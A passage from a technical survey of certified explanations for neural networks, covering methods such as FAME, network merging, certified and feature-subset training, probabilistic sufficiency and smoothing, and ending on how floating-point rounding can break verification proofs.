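Each feature could be freed on its own, but the three losses against rival 1 add up to 12, more than the lead of 10, so they cannot all be freed together. FAME picks the feature whose larger share of the two leads is smallest, which is feature 3, and then feature 1. Together they use up 5 of the 10 points against rival 1 and 11 of the 20 against rival 2. Freeing feature 2 as well would exceed the lead over rival 1, so it stays fixed.

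Choosing the largest possible set is a knapsack problem, and it is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. On four small networks, the simple rule's sets were within about nine features of an exact solver's on average, and the rule was 9 to 12 times as fast in a single round.

Initial bounds that let every feature vary may be too loose to guarantee any lead. FAME therefore computes them for a smaller region in which at most m features change, without specifying which ones. For a unit that sums 784 pixels, the range then has to cover only the m largest effects. Any set of up to m features that passes the test is irrelevant. FAME tries different values of m and frees the best set it finds. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free and at most m others changing, and repeats the process until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually.

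Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, using budgets of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. They also ran VeriX+ on FAME's results to remove any features that an exact verifier could still free. Each cell gives the average explanation size and the time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
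| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s on three of the four networks, even though FAME used an incomplete verifier. This is possible because a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. On the fourth, the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's were larger, although the paper claims consistent gains.

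The last column shows how far FAME's explanations were from minimal. The exact verifier removed about nine features on the convolutional MNIST network and fewer than one on each of the others. Boumazouza and colleagues report much larger "distances to minimality" for the two MNIST networks, 44 and 104 features. These seem to be counts of the features still to be settled after a round of attacks, which would make them upper limits on the gap. Nearly all of those features turned out to be necessary. The gap is measured from a minimal explanation contained in FAME's own, and the smallest explanation of the image could be smaller than that.

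The round of attacks applies the combined test described earlier to each remaining feature. If the 44 unsettled features are those left after the attacks, the attacks proved about 181 of the 225 features relevant on the fully connected MNIST network. This contrasts with Durand's experience that such attacks find nothing, but these networks are tiny. The fully connected one has 20 ReLU units.

### FAME on a residual network

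Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, in which connections skip some layers. The network was adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, and the explanations used the same budget. FAME finished on all 100 images, whereas VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory.

A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average because the initial bounds were loose. Repeated rounds with tighter regions raised this to 476 pixels, or 46 per cent of the image, in about 32 minutes per image. With an exact solver, the average was 478, which is strong evidence that shrinking the region matters more on deeper networks than choosing the set optimally.

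For the complete procedure, however, the paper reports an average of 241 freed pixels. The final stage tests the remaining features and can only add to the freed set, so the number should not have fallen. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the share of pixels certified on this network could be closer to a quarter than to a half. There is no exact run for comparison, so it is unknown how far the explanations are from minimal.

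### Verifying a smaller network

A verifier can also save time by working on a simplified network. The method by Bassan and colleagues merges units that behave similarly and widens the output ranges to cover the error this introduces. If a set of features is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged units and repeats the test.

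Their worked example has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the original network's score for the chosen class lies between 46 and 55, above the other class's range of 15 to 22. Merging all three hidden units widens the ranges to 31 to 59 and 12 to 28. These still do not overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that fixing features 2 and 3 guarantees the chosen class.

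With only feature 3 fixed, the merged network gives ranges of 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap, so it is undecided whether feature 3 alone is sufficient. Merging only two of the three units gives ranges of 37–55 and 8–22, which don't overlap, and this proves that feature 3 is sufficient.

Because the method keeps refining the network until it has decided each feature, it should reach the same explanation as the ordinary loop if both process the features in the same order. An incomplete loop that moves on from an undecided feature has no such guarantee, as the network with a, b and c showed. In practice, the result still depends on the verifier and its time limit.

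The method reduced computing time by 41 per cent on MNIST, 36 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on traffic signs. The difference is larger if the user stops early:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Explanation size, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Explanation size, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Merging too many units can make explanations larger. When Bassan and colleagues kept only 10 per cent of the units throughout, the MNIST explanations contained 507 pixels, more than with no merging. Keeping half of the units gave 285 pixels.

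### Scores and guarantees against one class

Researchers also used verified bounds to rank features before most of these methods existed. EVA, which Fel and colleagues presented in 2023, compares the lowest possible score of the chosen class with the highest possible score of its closest rival. As Durand describes it, EVA computes the overlap between them first with every feature free, then with one region of the image fixed. It treats a region as more important if fixing it shrinks the overlap more.

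Suppose the two ranges overlap by 3 with everything free, by 1 with region A fixed and by 2.5 with region B fixed. Region A then scores 2 and region B scores 0.5. The bounds behind these scores are sound, but the ranges still overlap in both cases, so neither region is proved sufficient. Loose bounds can also affect one region's score more than another's. Durand suggests using the scores to choose the order in which regions are tested, since a poor order could make an explanation larger but not incorrect.

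*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which provides a certificate against only one rival class, selected by the user. For a stop sign, the user might care much more about confusion with a 60 km/h sign than with a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then looks for the longest run of features, starting with the most sensitive, that can vary without the rival class's score reaching that of the original class.

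In an example with 16 features, the proof fails for all 16 and for the first eight, but succeeds for the first four. It then fails for the first six and succeeds for the first five, which become the explanation. This takes only five queries because each one after the first halves the remaining possibilities.

The highlighted features have almost the opposite meaning to those in a sufficient set. They rank as the most sensitive to the selected class, but ViTaX has certified that changing them within the budget cannot make that class win. Wang and colleagues describe this as an "even if" explanation, meaning that the sign will not be classified as a 60 km/h sign even if these features change. It may still be classified as a no-passing sign, because the proof does not cover other classes. The highlighted set is irrelevant in the sense used for abductive explanations only if the same proof succeeds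 against every rival class.

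## Training experiments: making irrelevance provable without emptying the explanation

The methods in the last two sections try to verify a given network faster. A network can also be trained to make irrelevance easier to prove. The additive models of Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation a proof needs by ruling out interactions between features. Robust training can also reduce it for an ordinary architecture, but full robustness leaves the explanation empty.

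### How robustness empties explanations

Wu and colleagues measured both effects in their work on VeriX+. They trained one small MNIST network in the ordinary way and another on a mix of clean images and adversarial examples. For correctly classified images, the average explanation was 177 pixels with the first network and 128 with the second. But the share of images with an empty explanation rose from 4 to 52 per cent.

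Wu and colleagues suggest that the second network needed fewer pixels because it had learned which ones carry the key information. The averages are weak evidence for this because they leave out the images with empty explanations. The average of 177 covers nearly all the images, while the average of 128 covers only the half on which the second network's decision could still flip.

### Adversarial and certified training

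Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Robust training tries to lower the worst loss that any allowed change to the image could cause. Computing that loss exactly is intractable, so researchers use an estimate from one side or the other:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from certified bounds

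Adversarial training uses the lower estimate. At each training step, it attacks the training images with projected gradient descent and then trains the network on the altered images. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of attack steps. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but their robustness is often hard to prove.

Certified training uses the upper estimate, which usually comes from interval arithmetic and takes about one extra pass through the network. Because training lowers this estimate directly, it favours parameters for which even loose bounds give a proof. This makes the network less accurate. In results Durand collects for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, a network trained on interval bounds alone classified 68 per cent of test images correctly and was provably robust on 56 per cent.

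Mixing the two estimates works better. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced a mixed loss called CC-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). For each rival class, it combines two versions of the chosen class's lead:

lead used in training = (1 − α) × lead under attack + α × certified lower bound on the lead

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure certified training. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80 per cent accuracy, with 64 per cent of images proved robust.

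Durand sets α to 0.001, but the bounds can still have a large influence. Suppose an attack reduces the lead to 0.3, while interval arithmetic guarantees only that the lead is at least −500. The combined lead is then about −0.2, so training still pushes the network strongly toward tighter bounds.

Durand computes the attack part of the loss with a single step to save time. Training on one-step attacks alone can fail badly, because the network may learn to resist only those attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such network had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.5 per cent for the best published network trained with a mixed loss. De Palma, Durand and colleagues find in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) that a certified component can prevent this failure.

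### Training on part of the image

Durand's Feature Subset Certified Training asks for robustness only to changes in selected pixels. Each training image x has a mask m, which assigns every pixel a 1 (fixed) or a 0 (free to change). The masked perturbation set contains the images that the network should classify like x:

M(x, m, ε) = all x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ where mᵢ = 1, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε where mᵢ = 0

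This is the same region as in the definition of an irrelevant set, with the free pixels as the set I. In effect, the training tries to make a chosen set of pixels provably irrelevant for each image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network for τ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. For each training image, compute how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score of the correct class. For colour images, average the sizes of these gradients over the channels.
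3. Free the share μ of pixels with the smallest gradients, and fix the rest.
4. Continue training with the CC-IBP loss, allowing both the attack and the bounds to change only the free pixels. The masks stay the same until the end.

With μ at 0 per cent this is ordinary training, and with μ at 100 per cent it is certified training on the whole image. The epoch τ must be late enough for the gradients to be meaningful, but early enough that the network has not yet adapted to the robustness goal. Durand tried μ at 5, 10 and 20 per cent and τ at epochs 5, 10 and 20. The final networks use epoch 10, with 5 per cent of pixels free at a training budget of 2/255 and 20 per cent at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, that is 51 or 204 of the 1,024 pixels.

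The loss does not penalise sensitivity to the fixed pixels, so an attack can still flip the decision by changing them, and explanations are therefore less likely to become empty. Training with CC-IBP at a small perturbation budget relaxes the goal differently, by letting every pixel change, but only slightly.

The masks exist only for training images, so the verifier has to find an irrelevant set for a new image without one. That set can contain a larger or smaller share of the pixels than was freed in training.

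### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Durand compared the methods on a seven-layer convolutional network, using 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. As before, an image passes if CROWN certifies some but not all features and AutoAttack flips the decision. Most training budgets are smaller than the test budget so that AutoAttack can still flip some decisions.

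The tables give the network's accuracy on the full test set, the share of images that pass, and the mean number of certified features per image. Each image has 1,024 features in CIFAR-10 and 4,096 in TinyImageNet. The first table is for a test budget of 4/255.

| Training method and budget | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Pass | Certified | TinyImageNet: accuracy | Pass | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
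| Ordinary | 90.3% | 99.7% | 20 | 54.8% | 99.0% | 23 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 88.8% | 61.0% | 112 | 52.6% | 91.1% | 340 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 82.7% | 40.0% | 234 | 41.4% | 76.3% | 741 |
| CC-IBP, 0.25/255 | 88.1% | 85.7% | 241 | 46.2% | 97.6% | 558 |
| CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 87.2% | 74.7% | 326 | 44.8% | 94.7% | 804 |
| Feature subset, 2/255 | 88.9% | 98.0% | 140 | 48.6% | 99.6% | 506 |

The second table is for a test budget of 8/255.

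| Training method and budget | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Pass | Certified | TinyImageNet: accuracy | Pass | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 97.7% | 7 | 54.8% | 88.7% | 6 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 82.7% | 70.7% | 84 | 41.4% | 92.5% | 263 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 73.9% | 59.3% | 130 | 29.3% | 88.2% | 617 |
| CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 87.2% | 99.7% | 134 | 44.8% | 99.7% | 306 |
| CC-IBP, 1/255 | 85.6% | 97.0% | 200 | 42.4% | 98.8% | 465 |
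| Feature subset, 4/255 | 87.6% | 99.7% | 171 | 44.5% | 99.8% | 684 |

The conflict is clearest on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Doubling CC-IBP's training budget raises the number of certified features from 241 to 326 but lowers the number of images that pass from 257 to 224. With feature subset training, 294 images pass, but the verifier certifies only 140 features on average. The new method therefore produces longer explanations, but almost none are empty.

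These averages include the images that fail, and images on which a network is robust probably have larger certified sets. The standard deviations that Durand reports limit how far the average for the images that pass can be from the overall average. Among the images that pass, the average must be at least about 190 features for CC-IBP at 0.25/255 and at most about 155 for feature subset training, so CC-IBP still certifies more. For adversarial training at 4/255, where 180 of the 300 images fail, the overall average of 234 is much less informative, because the images that pass could average as few as 50.

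The new method does better at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it matches the pass rate of CC-IBP at 0.5/255, certifies 37 more features and is slightly more accurate. On TinyImageNet, it certifies 684 features, more than any other method, and only two of the 1,000 images fail. The CC-IBP network closest to it in accuracy certifies fewer than half as many features.

The TinyImageNet results at 8/255 also show that robustness and non-empty explanations do not always conflict, since all but one of the robustly trained networks have a higher pass rate than the ordinary one.

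Part of the gain over ordinary training comes from the testing order. Durand uses an order based on CROWN's linear bounds, which favours robust networks. Under Wu and colleagues' original sensitivity order, the average for feature subset training on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 falls from 140 to 67.

### How far the comparison reaches

The evidence comes from one basic architecture, one mixed loss and two image datasets, with a single result for each setting. Durand's *Publications* page lists no separate paper on the method. Durand searched nine combinations of μ and τ for feature subset training, but mostly reused published settings for the CC-IBP networks, with a weaker attack and a smaller α. Better tuning might narrow the gaps. Durand expects it would do so for adversarial training at 8/255 on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell to 29 per cent.

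The masks select pixels by gradient, which is a heuristic. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, so a pixel with a small gradient may still matter when it changes by the full budget or when other pixels change too. The experiments also do not include random masks of the same size, which would show whether choosing pixels by gradient helps.

The explanations are still long. With 140 pixels certified as irrelevant, 884 remain, or 86 per cent of the image, and the test hardly ever identifies a relevant one among them. Durand sees the greatest challenge as training networks on which fast methods can both prove some features irrelevant and find the flips that show others are relevant. Durand suggests encouraging some features to be relevant during training, and learning the masks instead of fixing them by a rule.

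### Networks that output their own explanations

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) does learn the masks. The paper first shows that small explanations are hard to compute after training. For a ReLU network with n features, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to find one whose size is within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest. Its method, Sufficient Subset Training, trains the network to produce its own explanations.

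The network outputs the usual class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with the features outside the explanation altered. The loss penalizes wrong classifications, decisions that change on the altered image, and long explanations. In the version closest to formal explanations, projected gradient descent chooses the alterations, with a budget of 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly four times Durand's largest budget.

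Bassan and colleagues compared this version with SIS, the sampling-based method from an earlier section, applied to ordinarily trained networks. An explanation counts as faithful if the attack on the features outside it fails to change the network's prediction.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation size, new method | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Explanation size, SIS | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
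| Faithful, new method | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Faithful, SIS | 98.1% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| Change in accuracy, new method (percentage points) | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

The new explanations take a fraction of a millisecond to produce, while SIS needs between 4 and 262 seconds per image. On MNIST, they contain about 11 of the 784 pixels, far fewer than any certified explanation described so far. But they come without a proof, and on CIFAR-10 the attack refutes about a tenth of them. Durand also points out that the test uses the same kind of attack as the training, so the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

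The SIS figures also call for caution. On CIFAR-10, SIS explanations for an ordinarily trained network fix less than 1 per cent of the pixels, yet the attack finds no flip for 85 per cent of these explanations. AutoAttack succeeded on at least 293 of 300 images against Durand's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of only 8/255. The networks differ, and AutoAttack could change every pixel, but the large gap suggests that the weaker attack used on SIS missed many flips.

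It is also unclear whether the highlighted pixels matter. The training rewards small explanations and decisions that survive changes to everything else, and a fully robust network with an arbitrary small mask would do well on both. Measuring size, speed and faithfulness cannot detect such a network. An attack on all the features at once, as in Durand's test, could show that the true explanation is not empty by changing the decision.

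In a related MNIST experiment, Bassan and colleagues set the unselected pixels to zero and gradually reduced the penalty for long explanations. As they did, the explanations approached half of the image. They attribute this to the random starting values of the scores, which select an arbitrary half of the pixels that is probably sufficient. A network can therefore output a sufficient set without learning which features matter.

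### Meaningful features that robust networks ignore

Certified training may also change which parts of an image a network uses. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) studied this in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* by examining the proofs. For a set of allowed images, a verifier computes a range of values for each unit in the last hidden layer. They removed as many of these units as they could without breaking the robustness proof, starting with those that could affect the result least. They then mapped how strongly the range of the most important remaining unit depended on each input pixel.

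The experiments compared four kinds of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Proofs for ordinary networks depended partly on the background, and proofs for adversarially trained networks depended on it less. Certified training removed most of the dependence on the background, but also some of the dependence on the object itself. COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training, preserved more of the dependence on the object while still filtering out background. Switching to a different verifier left the most important unit unchanged in more than 95 per cent of cases.

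The comparison of background and object rests on visual inspection of example images. The maps show which pixels influence the network's internal values, even where that influence is too weak to flip the decision. The comparison does not show that certified training removes meaningful pixels from formal explanations. Every proof in the study establishes robustness to changes in all pixels, so the formal explanation is empty for each image with a proof. At a budget of 0.1, the certifiably trained network had such proofs for 473 of the 500 MNIST images tested.

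Later work reports similar findings on gradient-based explanations. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret, but this benefit does not extend to other kinds of data, where the training can make explanations less faithful. Durand, citing Banerjee and colleagues, writes that certified training regularises networks so strongly that their gradients become flat and saliency maps are very hard to interpret. Flat gradients would also make it harder to rank pixels for the masks in feature subset training, which is one reason to fix the masks early. Durand leaves open whether training on only part of the image makes saliency maps easier to interpret.

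## Sampling and smoothing: guarantees with a stated probability

Every certificate so far covers all allowed changes to the freed features. Even after special training, the resulting explanations can contain most of the image. If the decision only has to stay the same under most of these changes, explanations become shorter and can be certified for much larger models.

### Sufficient with probability δ

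Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, define this weaker requirement for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Take a classifier f, an input x and a number δ between 0 and 1. A set S of features is δ-relevant if

Pr( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where each feature of y outside S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The set S plays the role of a sufficient set, but fixing it preserves the decision only with probability δ. As *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes, δ = 1 gives back the strict definition.

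In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a classifier answers "yes" if a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row. The input is 01000010. Fixing bits 3, 4 and 5 guarantees the answer, and so does fixing bits 4, 5 and 6. If we fix only bits 4 and 5 and set the rest at random, the answer changes when bits 3 and 6 are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The set {4, 5} is therefore sufficient with probability 0.75.

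Wäldchen and colleagues consider the strict version too rigid for images. An attacker can often flip a decision by altering a small region, regardless of where the object is, so a strict sufficient set must cover much of the picture. They note that popular heuristics, including Anchors, already aim for the probabilistic version in practice.

The weaker requirement doesn't make the best explanation easier to find. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets and the probability for each must be calculated exactly. Sampling largely removes the need for exact calculation, because it fails only when the true probability is very close to δ. But there are still many sets to search, and unless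 P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest set reasonably well.

Dropping features one at a time is unreliable too, as the earlier example with two three-valued features showed. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard even for decision trees, although finding a minimal strict set for them takes polynomial time. In practice, sampling is therefore most useful for checking a set proposed by another method.

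### How many samples are enough

To check a set S, we draw random values for the other features N times, run the classifier on each result and record the share p̂ of runs that keep the decision. The true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than t:

Pr( |p̂ − p| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must not exceed 0.01. Solving for N gives

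N ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 5.298 / 0.005 ≈ 1,060.

If the decision stays the same in 98 per cent of 1,060 runs, we can be 99 per cent confident that the true probability of it staying the same is at least 93 per cent. Reducing the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 1 takes about 26,500 runs.

Fewer runs are enough if none of them flips the decision. If at least a share q of all draws would cause a flip, the chance of seeing none in N draws is at most (1 − q)^N. After 90 runs without a flip, we can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of draws cause one. After 459 such runs, the limit drops to 1 per cent.

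Neither formula contains the number of features or the size of the network. The check only requires running the classifier, so it works on models that no exact verifier can handle and on models whose parameters are secret.

The result contains two different probabilities. The 99 per cent is our confidence in the estimate, and we can raise that confidence by drawing more samples. The 93 per cent describes how the classifier responds to random changes, which we can measure more precisely with more samples but cannot change.

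### When a certificate and an attack are both correct

A classifier that computes OR on seven yes-or-no features outputs 1 unless all seven are 0, so it outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If we fix nothing and draw every feature at random, the output is 0 in one case out of 2⁷ = 128. The output stays 1 with probability 99.2 per cent, so the empty explanation passes at δ = 0.99.

An attack that sets all seven features to 0 flips the decision. The certificate still holds, because it allows the decision to flip in up to 1 per cent of cases. Under the strict definition, all seven features are logically relevant because each alone is a minimal sufficient set, whereas the probabilistic definition lets us drop all of them.

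The problem remains under a stricter threshold, because adding features makes the flip rarer. With 30 features instead of seven, the flip occurs in about one draw in a billion. We would need nearly five billion draws for a 99 per cent chance of seeing it, while someone who knows the rule can produce it at once. The toy classifier from the first section has the same problem at a budget of 1.01, where the first feature is sufficient with probability above 99.99 per cent under uniform sampling, although a flip exists.

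The probability also depends on the distribution we draw the values from. If each of the seven features is 0 with probability 0.9, all of them are 0 in 48 per cent of draws, and the empty explanation keeps the decision only 52 per cent of the time. Bassan and colleagues' version of the definition allows any distribution, which makes it more flexible, but the user has to justify the choice. For example, drawing pixels independently at random produces static that looks nothing like a photograph.

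If changes arise by chance, as with sensor noise, and the distribution resembles them, the probability may be more useful than a worst-case guarantee that fails because of one rare combination. The probability does not protect against an attacker, who can choose that combination deliberately.

### Averaging a model over random masks

Another approach applies random draws to the model instead of to the changes. The resulting guarantee can cover every change of a certain kind. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses this approach to certify explanations of large image and text models.

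They treat each image patch or piece of text as one feature, and test an explanation by setting everything outside it to zero. The explanation is consistent if the model still predicts the original class. It is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r more features never changes that prediction. In one of their examples, an image classifier predicts "goldfish" from the explanation alone, but "axolotl" after one more patch is revealed.

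Each feature outside the explanation can only be hidden or shown at its original value. The guarantee does not cover changing a feature to a new value, such as by repainting a patch, so it is narrower than irrelevance as defined in earlier sections.

Multiplicative Smoothing builds a new model from an existing one. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, sets the rest to zero, and averages the original model's class scores over all the copies. The proof of stability is short:

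1. Suppose we reveal one more feature. A share 1 − λ of the random masks hide it anyway, so the original model receives the same copies as before in those cases.
2. Each class score lies between 0 and 1, so its average can change by at most λ.
3. Revealing r features changes each average by at most rλ. The leading class may lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so the lead shrinks by at most 2rλ.
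4. The class therefore stays the same as long as r is less than the lead divided by 2λ.

With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.6, the radius is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so any two features can be revealed safely. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the radius is at most four features at λ = 1/8 and one at λ = 1/2.

The proof requires each feature to be kept in a fraction λ of the masks, but it doesn't require features to be kept independently of one another. Independent masking would need 2ⁿ copies to compute an exact average over n features. Xue and colleagues instead use 64 masks arranged so that, at λ = 1/8, each feature is kept in exactly eight. This makes the average exact, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

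The guarantee holds only for the averaged model, however, not the original one. Someone who wants the guarantee has to use the averaged model, which needs 64 runs per input and uses very little of the image in each run. Xue and colleagues divide images into 64 patches, so at λ = 1/8 each copy shows eight of them. If an explanation hides three quarters of the image, each copy shows only about two.

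Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their models on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as λ decreased. ResNet50, a convolutional network, lost the most accuracy. Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less. Both are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of pieces. Xue and colleagues call the loss small, but a later paper with two of the same authors calls the trade-off severe.

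The certified radii are also small. In a DebugML blog post, Xue and colleagues report that at λ = 1/8, about 20 per cent of 2,000 ImageNet images had explanations that were consistent and stable to a radius of at least 1 per cent of the image. One patch is 1.6 per cent of the image, so the share with a guarantee for one whole patch may be lower. When they instead searched for flips by attack, on 250 images, the radius within which they found none often reached half the image, much larger than the certified radii.

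Hiding a feature changes each average by at most λ, just as revealing one does, so the proof also covers removing features. If the certified radius is at least 1, as it must be to be useful, we can remove any single feature from the explanation and the masked input will keep its class. The certificate shows that the averaged model is steady around the explanation, but not which features matter.

### Counting how often an explanation holds

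Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, return to the original model and accept a weaker guarantee. Their stability rate at radius r is the share of all ways to reveal up to r more features that leave the class unchanged. They estimate it in three steps:

1. Choose how many features to reveal, from 0 to r, giving each number a probability proportional to how many sets of that size exist.
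2. Choose that many hidden features at random and reveal them.
3. Run the model, and repeat. The estimate is the share of runs that keep the class.

Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of runs. Jin and colleagues use 150, which keeps the error below 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence.

The experiments used Vision Transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each explanation was the top quarter of the features as ranked by a method such as LIME or SHAP. For images, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random selection. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa.

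The rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. For one image, LIME's and SHAP's explanations overlap heavily, but DebugML gives a rate of 0.37 for LIME's and 0.76 for SHAP's when up to two patches are added. In another case, adding three patches changes the prediction from sea turtle to coral reef.

The rate is harder to interpret at large radii. An explanation of 49 patches leaves 147 hidden. Most subsets of those 147 patches contain roughly half of them, so at a radius of 100 nearly all draws reveal between 55 and 92 patches, and draws that reveal only two or three almost never occur. An explanation could therefore have a rate near 1 at radius 100 even if adding three patches usually changes the class. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, which is to compute a separate rate for each number of added features and take the lowest.

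Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling test for "hard" stability, which requires that no addition change the class. An explanation passes if the class stays the same in every sampled run. But 150 such runs show, with 90 per cent confidence, only that at most about 1.5 per cent of additions change the class. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of 147 patches, so up to about 8,000 of them could still change it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

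Light smoothing can raise the stability rate. Jin and colleagues prove that averaging over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the rate by λ. With λ = 1/2, a bound of 0.8 rises to 0.9. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rate itself rises, but it generally did in the experiments, especially for the ResNets. The models also kept most of their accuracy when λ was 0.5 or above.

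### Finding the features an attacker changed

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) certifies that an explanation exposes an attack. The method applies to models that classify many random groups of words from a text and take a majority vote. A word's importance is proportional to the fraction of the groups containing it that were assigned to the winning class.

Suppose there are two classes, 65 per cent of the groups vote for the first, and each group contains a fifth of the words. An attacker changes one word and the second class wins. Only the 20 per cent of groups that contain the changed word can change their votes. At least 15 percentage points must have moved to the second class, so at least 75 per cent of the groups with the changed word now vote for it. For an average word, the figure is at most 55 per cent, so the changed word stands out.

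The theorem extends this reasoning to several changed words and accounts for other words that already had high scores. If an attacker changes up to T words and flips the decision, at least r of the changed words appear among the e words with the highest scores. The theorem gives the value of r, which can be zero. In the experiments, the certified share r/T rose with e and fell with T.

This guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including a deliberately chosen one. It has a stated probability, 99 per cent in these experiments, only because the method estimates the votes from 10,000 random groups. The stability rate, by contrast, is based on random changes.

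A strict explanation of the altered text always includes at least one changed word, because restoring the changed words also restores the original prediction. EnsembleSHAP can guarantee more than one changed word and can do so for far larger models, but only for models that vote in this way.

Its scores take almost no extra time, because the model has already computed the votes. Applying LIME or Shapley values to the whole ensemble could take a million runs, so Wang and Jia applied them to the underlying model instead. This may put those methods at a disadvantage. The table shows how often deleting the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores changed the ensemble's decision. The underlying model was BERT, a transformer for text.

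| | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, EnsembleSHAP | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| No attack, Shapley values | 32.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| After word substitutions, EnsembleSHAP | 68.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| After word substitutions, Shapley values | 60.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

Deleting the words with the highest EnsembleSHAP scores usually undid a decision that an attack had caused by changing a few words. On ordinary AG News texts, more than 80 per cent of decisions stayed the same after the deletion. The remaining, lower-scored words were enough to support those decisions, so a low EnsembleSHAP score does not certify that a word is irrelevant.

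## Checks on the certificates: numerical soundness and meaning

The certificates from exact and approximate verification describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, and they depend on thousands of lines of verifier code. Because computers round numbers and code has bugs, a certificate can be false for the network that runs in practice. An attack refutes the certificate if it flips the decision by changing only features certified as irrelevant.

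### How rounding can break a proof

Many networks run in single precision, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. Whole numbers up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) fit exactly. Just above that, only even numbers fit, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216.

Take a network with one feature, a, one ReLU unit and two classes:

h = ReLU(a + 16,777,216)

score of class 1 = h − 16,777,216

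score of class 2 = 0.5

The input is a = 2 and the budget is 1, so a can take any value from 1 to 3.

1. In exact arithmetic the large constant cancels, and the score of class 1 is simply a. It is never below 1, so class 1 always wins, and a verifier correctly certifies a as irrelevant.
2. In single precision at a = 2, h is 16,777,218, which fits exactly. Class 1 scores 2 and wins.
3. At a = 1, h should be 16,777,217, but the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Class 1 now scores 0, and class 2 wins.

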